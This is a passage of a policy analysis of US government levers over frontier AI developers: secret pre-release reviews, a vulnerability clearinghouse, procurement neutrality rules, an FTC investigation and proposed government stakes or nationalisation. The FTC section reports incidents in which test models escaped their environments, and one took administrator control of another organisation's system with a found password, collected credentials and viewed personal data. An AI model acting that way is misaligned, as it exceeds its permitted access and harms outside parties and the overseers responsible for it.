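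Officials also affected who could use models already in limited release. Anthropic gives selected defenders its strongest cyber model through Project Glasswing. According to Leicht, Anthropic wanted to admit more organisations but the government stopped it. News reports in July described officials deciding who got access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models, including through Daybreak, OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing. The White House denied this.

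Some evidence emerged later from a lawsuit over the framework, in which government lawyers had to list the documents they were withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which includes 28 messages to AI companies dated between 25 June and 17 September. The first was sent five weeks before the framework was complete. The lawyers describe the messages as identifying partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model", and say the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office. This suggests that companies proposed names and officials approved them. A company on the list still needed an official's clearance, though the White House could fairly say that it did not pick the customers.

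Officials may have had good reasons for every choice, such as putting power companies ahead of advertising firms, but outsiders would not find out if the reasons were bad. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving a new model to one political party's national committee before an election and refusing it to the other party's. No one has produced evidence of anything like that, but neither the order nor any published rule would require officials to disclose it.

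### Gold Eagle

Another part of the order has attracted much less criticism. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with other agencies and private companies, and the administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to Inside Privacy. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can repair them. If ten companies scan the same free software library, its few volunteer maintainers may receive ten reports of one bug while a worse one goes unrepaired. Gold Eagle is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, and get the most urgent repairs to users first. According to the launch statement (White House (2026)), Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities.

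This is a sensible job for a government, because no single company can see what all the others have found. It is also risky, because a list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to attackers, and the NSA, which advises the Treasury on the clearinghouse, breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. The terms on which companies take part are not public. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that works against authoritarianism, asked for them, but the government's list of records contains none described that way. The group also told the court in September that Gold Eagle depended on statutory protections due to expire at the end of that month (Protect Democracy (2026)). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in 2027.

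### Seven withheld pages

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day staff briefed companies, and three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish it (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). But officials also told the companies they would hold a public event later in the month to promote the framework, according to Semafor.

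Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither phrase clearly. The order's only test is cyber capability, but "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons, which would be reasonable, or almost anything else that worries an official.

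The framework leaves out open-weight models. This is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. One explanation is that many of the best open models are Chinese, and their makers would be very unlikely to hand them to the NSA. Nvidia, whose chief executive favours open models, also had staff at the August meetings. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the companies they were considering adding open models later.

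Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with certain exemptions. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The framework also mattered to investors. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) notes that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and an official who can delay their next product can affect the value of those shares.

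The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would not release any of them, even in part. The records were the framework, the 24 May draft of the order, and the 28 messages about partners. The government cited the draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle, and withheld it as confidential advice. It withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

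That claim fits poorly with the White House official's statement to Axios in August that officials need not broadcast things to everyone just because they are unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the framework afterwards, which the rules allow even after a request arrives. A judge can read the seven pages in private and order the government to release the harmless parts, though judges often defer to officials on security. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the withheld records, and the framework remained unpublished.

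### Written rules or private requests

Critics on the left and right agree on the main objection. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, calls the result an involuntary approval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor it would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything from the Biden administration. They reason that a company under a written licensing law knows what it must do and can challenge a refusal in court, whereas a company that receives a phone call has to guess what will satisfy the caller. Because the company remembers the export order, it is likely to comply, which leaves no decision for a court to review. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a mandatory permit without a statute. If so, an informal threat gave officials a power that Congress had never granted.

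The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, worries that officials might ask for concessions unrelated to hacking in return for ending a delay. A company earns nothing from a model until it is released, so it will give up a lot to end the wait. An administration could also make different demands of different companies. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the next president could undo any executive safeguards as easily as this one made them, and therefore calls for Congress to act.

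Defenders of the framework reasonably point to speed. Models improve within months, while an ordinary federal rule can take a year or more, so a detailed statute might require tests that were already obsolete. The developers quickly won their exemption for A/B testing through private discussion, and OpenAI waited less than two weeks for GPT-5.6. A formal licensing office might have been slower, and small companies would find it harder than large ones to afford the lawyers it would require. These are reasons to keep the rules flexible, but officials can still publish flexible rules.

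How voluntary the review is depends on what happens to a company that declines, and no developer is publicly known to have declined. OpenAI's compliance doesn't prove that it feared the consequences of refusing, because a company with a powerful new hacking tool might want the government's opinion anyway. But Altman's "Bad news" shows that OpenAI would have preferred to launch without the delay.

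### What officials can safely publish

The argument for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If the NSA published its test problems, developers could train their models on them, by accident or on purpose, and the scores would mean little. Publishing the problems might also reveal real flaws in systems still in use. Even the threshold could help an adversary, because it would show what the NSA considers dangerous and perhaps what it can detect. A developer could also tune a model to score just below the threshold.

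Cooley notes that European regulators publish their criteria. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Publishing that threshold reveals nothing about weapons, but it is a crude measure of danger, because a small model trained specifically for hacking could fall below the threshold. Secretly testing what a model can do is probably the better way to tell whether it is dangerous.

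None of this explains why the procedure must be secret. Knowing which office hears a complaint, or how many days it has to answer, would teach a foreign spy little about hacking. More than two dozen organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump in September to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may have to stay confidential, but asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It argues that sharing these only with the biggest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs them to write a law.

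Publishing the names of trusted partners is harder to justify because it could show attackers which banks have had their software checked by the best models and which have not. The government could instead publish its criteria for choosing partners and the number in each industry, and let an inspector general check the names for favouritism.

### Who gains from classification

Leicht thinks the secrecy will reinforce itself. Once the NSA sees every new model first, its analysts will find something worrying in some of them. They can delay a release without blocking it by taking a few more days over the tests. As more of the information becomes classified, fewer outsiders can judge whether the agencies are doing the work well. The agencies can then argue that only they have the knowledge and secure facilities for the next task, and each new task strengthens that argument.

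The telephone-records programme gives this some support, since a doubtful reading of the law lasted seven years while only insiders knew of it. The order also gives the central decision to the NSA director, while the Commerce Department is only consulted, through its standards institute, NIST. So far, however, civilian offices rather than intelligence agencies have visibly used the new powers. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department shut down Fable and restored it, the national cyber director's office handled the lists of partners, and the Treasury leads Gold Eagle. Secrecy has mostly protected the political appointees in these offices. Leicht fears both spies and "capricious political appointees", but keeping AI out of the intelligence agencies would do little to restrain the appointees.

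CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre within NIST, is the main civilian alternative. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick renamed it in 2025. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Leicht describes its revival as a return from "what seemed like a deathbed", and sees it as evidence that a competent civilian agency can win work back even when officials are frightened. But in August, according to Campus Technology, the White House was still deciding NIST's role in the new reviews.

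CAISI has advantages over the NSA. It can work with university researchers who have no security clearance, and it has published evaluations of Chinese models that outsiders can criticise. The NSA could keep the secret cyber tests while CAISI ran the rest of the review and published what it safely could. But CAISI's staff work for Lutnick. The Congressional Research Service also notes that CAISI's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require it to publish results. Its evaluation of Fable's safeguards, for example, is still unpublished.

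## Federal pressure on what models say and how they are designed

A review before release can delay a model. Federal officials can also influence what a model says, without a new law. President Trump has set political conditions on the models that agencies buy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could change how it designs its models.

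### The order against "woke" AI

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). In it, he blamed "diversity, equity, and inclusion" for AI answers that suppress or distort facts, and complained of a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. Google had stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people in February 2024 after it made this kind of error, depicting Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse.

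The order defines two principles and tells agencies to buy only language models that follow them. The White House budget director restated both in guidance to agencies that December (Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*):

- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
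- **Ideological neutrality:** the model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

Read literally, the broad exception at the end would let a company sell an agency a model with a socialist or libertarian outlook, as long as the company showed users the instructions that produced it.

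Every vendor has to supply its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report offending answers, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. An agency can ask for more, such as the standing instructions the model receives, the kinds of output its filters block, the results of tests for political bias, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

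If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default and, under the order, charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. Vought also told agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment". Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies about something material to payment can owe three times the government's loss. A vendor that knowingly exaggerated the results of its bias tests could therefore owe these damages in addition to losing the contract.

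The guidance does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it there too. It will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies have had to include the requirements in new solicitations since December 2025, and should add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts.

No agency is publicly known to have refused, changed or ended a contract because a model broke the principles. Trump called Anthropic "woke" when he banned Claude in February 2026, but officials defended the ban by citing the dispute over military use.

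An earlier test came from xAI's model Grok, which praised Hitler in posts on X two weeks before Trump signed the order. Citing the order, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the budget office to keep Grok out of government. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, instead offered Grok to all of them for 42 cents per agency. By then xAI had apologised and changed Grok's instructions, and Vought had not yet issued the guidance. The deal is poor evidence of favouritism, because Elon Musk had quarrelled publicly with Trump that summer, but it suggests that officials didn't regard even a notorious failure of neutrality as disqualifying.

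The Brennan Center (2025) predicted that the policy would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Both criticisms can be right, because almost every vendor can pass a vague standard that nobody checks closely, until an official takes an interest in one of them. Suppose a model's answer to a Treasury employee is that tariffs raise consumer prices. An official who disagrees could call the answer ideological, the developer could call it truth-seeking, and the policy's definitions don't settle which of them is right.

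A vendor can make that argument by challenging a termination for default before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, an option developers lack under the secret framework for new models. But if a vendor quietly retrains its model to avoid the dispute, a judge has nothing to review.

### Where buying ends and coercion begins

The Supreme Court most recently drew the line between persuasion and coercion in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. Some Lloyd's policies for gun owners broke state law. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), Vullo told the executives that her department would be less interested in pursuing the violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

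The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA could sue. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not threaten legal penalties to punish or suppress its views. Judges consider the official's words, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Vullo remained free to prosecute the insurance violations, but if the NRA's account was true, the First Amendment forbade her from offering leniency on them in exchange for cutting off the NRA.

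The government has more freedom when it is buying something. It can decide what its own brochures say and turn down a writer who wants to say something else. But the Court has limited what the government can demand in return for its money. In a 2013 case about AIDS funding, the Court held that Congress could define the programme it was paying for but could not make recipients adopt the government's view of prostitution as their own. In 1996 it ruled that a Kansas county could not end a rubbish haulier's contract merely because he had criticised the county commissioners.

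As written, the "woke AI" order is lawful. An agency that wants a neutral model to answer taxpayers' questions can specify one, much as it specifies the range of a truck. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump conceded in the order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold privately. At the signing, he encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology. Under *Vullo*, such encouragement is legal, but telling a company to change how its public chatbot talks about the president or lose its federal contracts would be coercion.

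Developers usually sell the same underlying model to everyone. A company can give agencies a version with separate instructions without changing the public's version. But if it has to change the model's training to satisfy an agency, the change may reach every customer. The government would then have influenced private conversations without ordering anyone to change them.

A rule that required neutrality in every model on the market would face a much harder test. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said the government may not correct the mix of private speech because it considers the mix biased. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case. A developer has a better argument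 that its own choices are speech, since deciding how a model should discuss abortion resembles an editor's work. That argument would be weaker for a decision about how to store passwords.

Users are badly placed to enforce any of this. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued federal officials for pressing companies to remove their posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the users could not show that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals. Someone whose chatbot had become more flattering to the government would face the same problem. Even the NRA, which had a direct grievance, had trouble getting compensation because an appeals court decided in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages.

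### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC opened its investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent each company a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that agencies use to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

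On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The same day, Anthropic published the filing for its initial public offering, in which it warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

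The filing also describes incidents that would interest a regulator. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that four models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error had left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet. One early model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected and found no sign that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

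The FTC can investigate these events without an AI statute because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

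The FTC could probably make a deception case against an AI company more easily than an unfairness case over escaped models. Investigators can compare what the company told customers about safety with what its engineers recorded at the time, which would explain the request for marketing materials. In an unfairness case, the people whose systems a model entered could hardly have avoided the intrusion, but they were not the company's customers, and the FTC would have to show substantial injury.

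### How an inquiry becomes a design requirement

A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand for documents. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Judges usually enforce it as long as the subject is within the agency's authority and the documents are reasonably relevant. The company therefore gets a hearing before any penalty, though the government has to prove fairly little to win.

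Most companies that the FTC accuses eventually settle by signing an order that typically lasts 20 years and exposes them to fines for each violation. These orders can impose detailed requirements on a product. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete the facial-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on facial recognition for surveillance. A settlement with Anthropic might specify how it isolates models during tests or which credentials an AI agent may use. Such requirements would be sensible and closely related to the subject of the investigation.

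A settlement can also contain terms that no court would have imposed. When the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merged in 2025, the FTC made them promise not to steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. The commission said this protected competition, but the settlement shows that an agency with broad powers can obtain political terms from a company that wants to close a deal. A developer preparing to sell shares may be as eager to settle. In December 2025, Trump told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

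### An old duty and a new suspicion

Congress gave the FTC its power over unfair and deceptive practices in 1938, and it would be strange to exempt AI companies from a law that covers other consumer products. Both companies had also disclosed serious incidents before the FTC sent them the same kind of subpoena, though it has not said what prompted it to start looking in the summer. On the day of the subpoenas, state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. State officials therefore share the federal suspicion that AI companies' safety claims don't match their products.

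Suspicion about the investigation's motive starts with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body. Days before the subpoenas, the Force had announced an industry-wide duty to report incidents. Ferguson therefore helps make the administration's AI policy and also decides which AI companies to investigate, and his commission has had no Democratic check since Trump dismissed its Democratic members in 2025. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, but a spokesperson confirmed the demand for testimony the day Anthropic began pitching its shares.

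Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that it could face "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its positions on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It listed possible selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with staff visas. Curi, in her October report, took the testimony demands as apparent confirmation of the warning. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since OpenAI got the same subpoena and people elsewhere had to testify too. The warning proves little, because companies selling shares list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's list fills about 94 pages and includes human extinction (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Still, Judge Lin found that other officials had retaliated against the company, so its fear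 is more than boilerplate.

If the FTC did act from spite, a court could stop it. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after finding that the agency had probably issued it to punish the group's reporting on X. Anthropic would have a harder time winning such a case, because a model that breaks into someone else's computer gives the FTC a good reason to investigate, regardless of what Ferguson thinks of the company. Under *Vullo*, officials can still pursue real violations. But the FTC would violate *Vullo* if it offered to go easy on the security failures in return for Anthropic softening its public criticism or changing its model's political opinions. The FTC would probably make such an offer in private, and a company that accepted it would have little reason to tell anyone.

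Even an investigation with proper motives could do harm if it discouraged companies from looking for problems. Anthropic learned what its models had done by testing them and reviewing the results. It has since suspended some of its pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training environments, which may be prudent but also means it will learn less about what its next models can do. If the FTC treats every incident a company discovers as evidence against that company, other developers may run fewer tests or keep less detailed records. The FTC could reduce that risk by publishing what credit it will give for prompt disclosure and reserving its heaviest penalties for companies that hid an incident or misled their customers about it.

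## Government stakes in AI companies and calls to nationalise them

A government that buys shares in a company remains a shareholder until it sells them, whereas an FTC investigation eventually ends. President Trump suggested in June 2026, and again in an interview published in October, that the government might take shares in the leading AI companies. By then it had acquired none in OpenAI or Anthropic, but it had made deals with Intel, US Steel and Nvidia that show how a stake can work as leverage.

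### From OpenAI's pitch to Sanders's bill

The idea of government stakes came partly from the industry. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been discussing it with Sam Altman for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, and American households would receive some of the returns. The company proposed such a fund in a 13-page policy paper in April, though Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* called the proposed mechanisms vague.

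On 5 June Trump told reporters that the arrangement "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). Industry supporters had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted each leading company to give the government a 5% stake (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A source told Reuters the same day that the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake. When TIME asked Trump in September whether he would nationalise the frontier developers, he said no. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

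Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wants far more. His bill of 18 June would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI operations first. A commission of seven would vote the shares, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but it changed the bargaining. A company facing a 50% tax may find a voluntary gift of 5% cheap, especially if the gift gives the government a reason to want the company to succeed.

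### Three deals and what they bought

*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the libertarian Cato Institute that the US government has stakes in roughly 20 private companies, counting warrants (rights to buy shares later) and "golden shares" (which carry special powers). The three deals below differ so much that the percentage owned is a poor guide to the control acquired.

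| | Intel | US Steel | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | About 10% of the shares | One golden share, with no claim on profits | No shares: 15%, later 25%, of certain sales to China |
| **Votes** | Must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions; no board seat | Veto over listed decisions; may appoint one director | None |
| **Legal basis** | Grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and a military chip programme | The president's power over foreign takeovers | Export licences, then an import tariff |
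| **Later use** | Trump cites its rising value as a gain for the country | Officials kept an Illinois plant working | Trump raised the government's cut |

In August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over investments in Chinese companies. About two weeks later, the government reached a deal to take a tenth of the company, and Tan kept his job. The government agreed to pay $8.9 billion, mostly from grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet received. In the CEOInterviews clip *Donald Trump on government equity stakes*, Trump recalls the offer as "we'll help you, but you have to give us 10% of the company". Congress wrote the CHIPS Act to subsidise factories, and the Act did not plainly authorise officials to turn the subsidies into shares.

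Intel's share price then rose sharply. By May 2026 the government's stake was worth more than $50 billion, and Trump said he "should have asked for more", according to Malay Mail (2026). As a shareholder the government has little formal power over Intel, although it can buy up to another 5% cheaply if the company gives up majority control of its chip factories. Intel got its deal after the president called for its chief executive to resign, so it may also go along with requests that officials have no contractual right to make.

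The government acquired no economic interest in US Steel, but it gained much more control. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, needed clearance to buy US Steel in 2025 because the Defense Production Act lets the president block foreign takeovers on security grounds. Trump approved the purchase on condition that the government receive the golden share, which means US Steel needs consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants. Trump personally exercises these powers while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments exercise them afterwards.

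Officials soon used the power, which the government had obtained in a security review, to overrule US Steel on how to run an unprofitable plant. In September 2025, the company planned to stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the 800 or so workers there. Lutnick told US Steel that the administration would not allow it, and the company reversed itself within days. The intervention protected jobs, which Trump had openly made one purpose of the deal, but its link to national security is weak.

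Nvidia gave the government a share of revenue instead of stock. In April 2025 the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter barring it from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. That August officials agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 for a 25% cut. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control act bars fees for licence applications. In January 2026 the administration partly got around these bans by imposing a tariff on the chips, most of which come from Taiwan, when they enter the United States on their way to China.

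If the chips would give China's military a dangerous advantage, a 25% payment to the government does not reduce the danger. Defenders of the deal can reply that the risk is moderate, that China will otherwise build its own chips, and that the public should be paid for bearing some risk. But the government now earns money only when it approves a sale, so outsiders have reason to wonder whether officials are basing approvals on the security risk or the revenue.

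The companies had little incentive to challenge these terms, and others may be unable to. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority in 2008 to demand nearly 80% of the insurer AIG in exchange for a rescue loan. An appeals court threw out that ruling two years later because a shareholder had brought the case and the claim belonged to AIG, which had declined to sue. A developer that hands over shares to end a licensing problem would probably also decline to sue.

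### An owner that is also the regulator

If the Treasury owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline would send customers to OpenAI and raise the value of the government's shares. Delaying OpenAI's next model would lower their value. Officials might make both decisions honestly, but nobody outside the government could be sure, especially if the evidence were classified.

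According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and would let the government profit from the company's growth. The money alone may not sway officials much. If a safety delay cut that company's value by a tenth, a government with a 5% stake would lose $15 billion on paper, or about 0.2% of annual federal spending. The government also already profits from every successful company's growth through taxes.

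Unlike tax revenue, gains on shares come from particular companies, and their value is visible every day in the share price. Presidents care about such prices. Trump complained to Fortune about the Intel profit, asking, "Do I get credit for it?" A president who has promised voters dividends from OpenAI would find it embarrassing to shut down its best product. Trump is already reluctant to restrain the industry. In an interview published by TIME (2026), he said regulation "can put you out of business" and that he wanted America to keep winning.

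Altman's plan for every leading developer to give the government the same percentage stake would reduce the temptation to favour one of them. But the government would be tempted to protect the whole group against newcomers, because it would profit from doing so. It would also have a financial reason to dislike open-weight models, which people can run without paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the shares to a fund whose managers have no contact with regulators, and by forbidding the fund to vote. Norway, which Sanders cites as a model, goes further by investing its sovereign wealth fund's oil money only abroad, so Norwegian regulators do not oversee companies that the fund owns. An American AI fund on Sanders's plan would instead hold a half stake in the companies that Washington most needs to regulate.

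### A voice, a return, or both

Sanders wants the government to have this influence. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that developers built their models from books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth and be able to block decisions that would hurt it. The tax scholars who devised the scheme make a similar case in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, which describes the public as owners with a voice inside the firms. A regulator usually learns of a plan late, if at all, while a director can ask about it at the board meeting where executives propose it.

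Sanders's commission would be better protected from presidential control than Trump's golden share, because Congress would draw up the list of nominees. But Trump has dismissed Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress designed to be independent. A president who could do the same to the commission would control half the votes at every major developer.

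The return is also less certain than the headline figures suggest. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says a 5% annual dividend (about $350 billion) would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Some of the companies lose money (OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to Lichtenberg), and companies without profits seldom pay dividends. If the companies' dividends fell short, the fund would have to sell shares to pay the public, which would reduce its votes. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but a fall in share prices would still reduce the public's wealth and its dividend.

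OpenAI's 5% would yield much less. If the company were worth $3 trillion, as in Axios' example, the public's holding would be worth $150 billion, and a 5% annual payout would give each American about $22. Trump would need Congress to appropriate the money first, because the Constitution bars spending from the Treasury without an appropriation. A passive stake of this size would give the public a modest return and almost no say in the companies' decisions, but it would still give the president a reason to favour them.

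The bill might not survive in court either. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that taking half the stock would violate the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and the government doesn't compensate people for taxes. Judges would have to decide whether a transfer that gives the government half the votes in a few named kinds of company counts as a tax.

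### Thierer's case against every kind of ownership

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute puts full nationalisation and small equity "partnerships" in the same category and rejects both. He argues that when the government owns part of an industry, officials have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and companies put their effort into pleasing them, which slows progress and benefits China. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who took over the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1970s and found it so protective of the airlines it regulated that he helped to abolish it.

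The airline board owned no airlines, however, so the lessons of its history concern close regulation of any kind and would apply equally to a licensing office for AI models. Thierer's worry about speech isn't specific to government ownership either. He describes how Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage of the Iran war and jokes about Trump, but Carr could do this without the government owning shares in the broadcasters.

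The US Steel case supports his argument much better. If one share let officials overrule the company about a mill in Illinois, a similar share in OpenAI could let them overrule it about how a model discusses an election. *Vullo* restricts threats by a regulator, but a government director who raises the matter at a board meeting can call it ordinary corporate governance. This is a strong argument against vetoes and board seats and a weaker one against non-voting shares, although those still leave the conflict of interest.

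Thierer would rather use broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. David Sacks has also warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that is already under way. A few hours after Sacks published the warning, Trump told reporters that he liked the idea of a partnership.

### Ackerman and the case for taking everything

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news site Zeteo on 30 October, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) says he thinks even half is too little. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few untrustworthy billionaires. He notes that an Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10% and is still building it. Ackerman argues that either such people are telling the truth, in which case no private company should own the technology, or they are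 exaggerating to raise the value of their shares.

Many readers took the column for a bailout plan. Ackerman replied three days later in a preface to the reprint, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should get nothing, and he proposed using the Defense Production Act. But the act does not let the president confiscate a company. The original 1950 version let the government requisition property, with compensation, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. A president who seized OpenAI under what remains of the act would face both the Takings Clause and *Youngstown*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills even though he had left their owners in place to run them.

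Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, yet public ownership through the Defense Production Act would give the technology to the president and probably the Pentagon. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay on his site Forever Wars, calls the state the only power that can match the billionaires'. That may be so, but it leaves open what could counter the state's power once it owned their models.

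Others would wait for the companies to fail before nationalising them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that both developers began as safer alternatives to Google and Meta and then gave in to the same commercial incentives. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that any bailout should bring public ownership, unlike the bank rescues of 2008. Nationalising a bankrupt company raises fewer legal problems, because its shares cost little and its owners may be glad to sell. Altman himself has wondered aloud whether a government project should build the most advanced AI. But none of these proposals would work as a safety measure if the government had to wait for a stock-market crash before acting.

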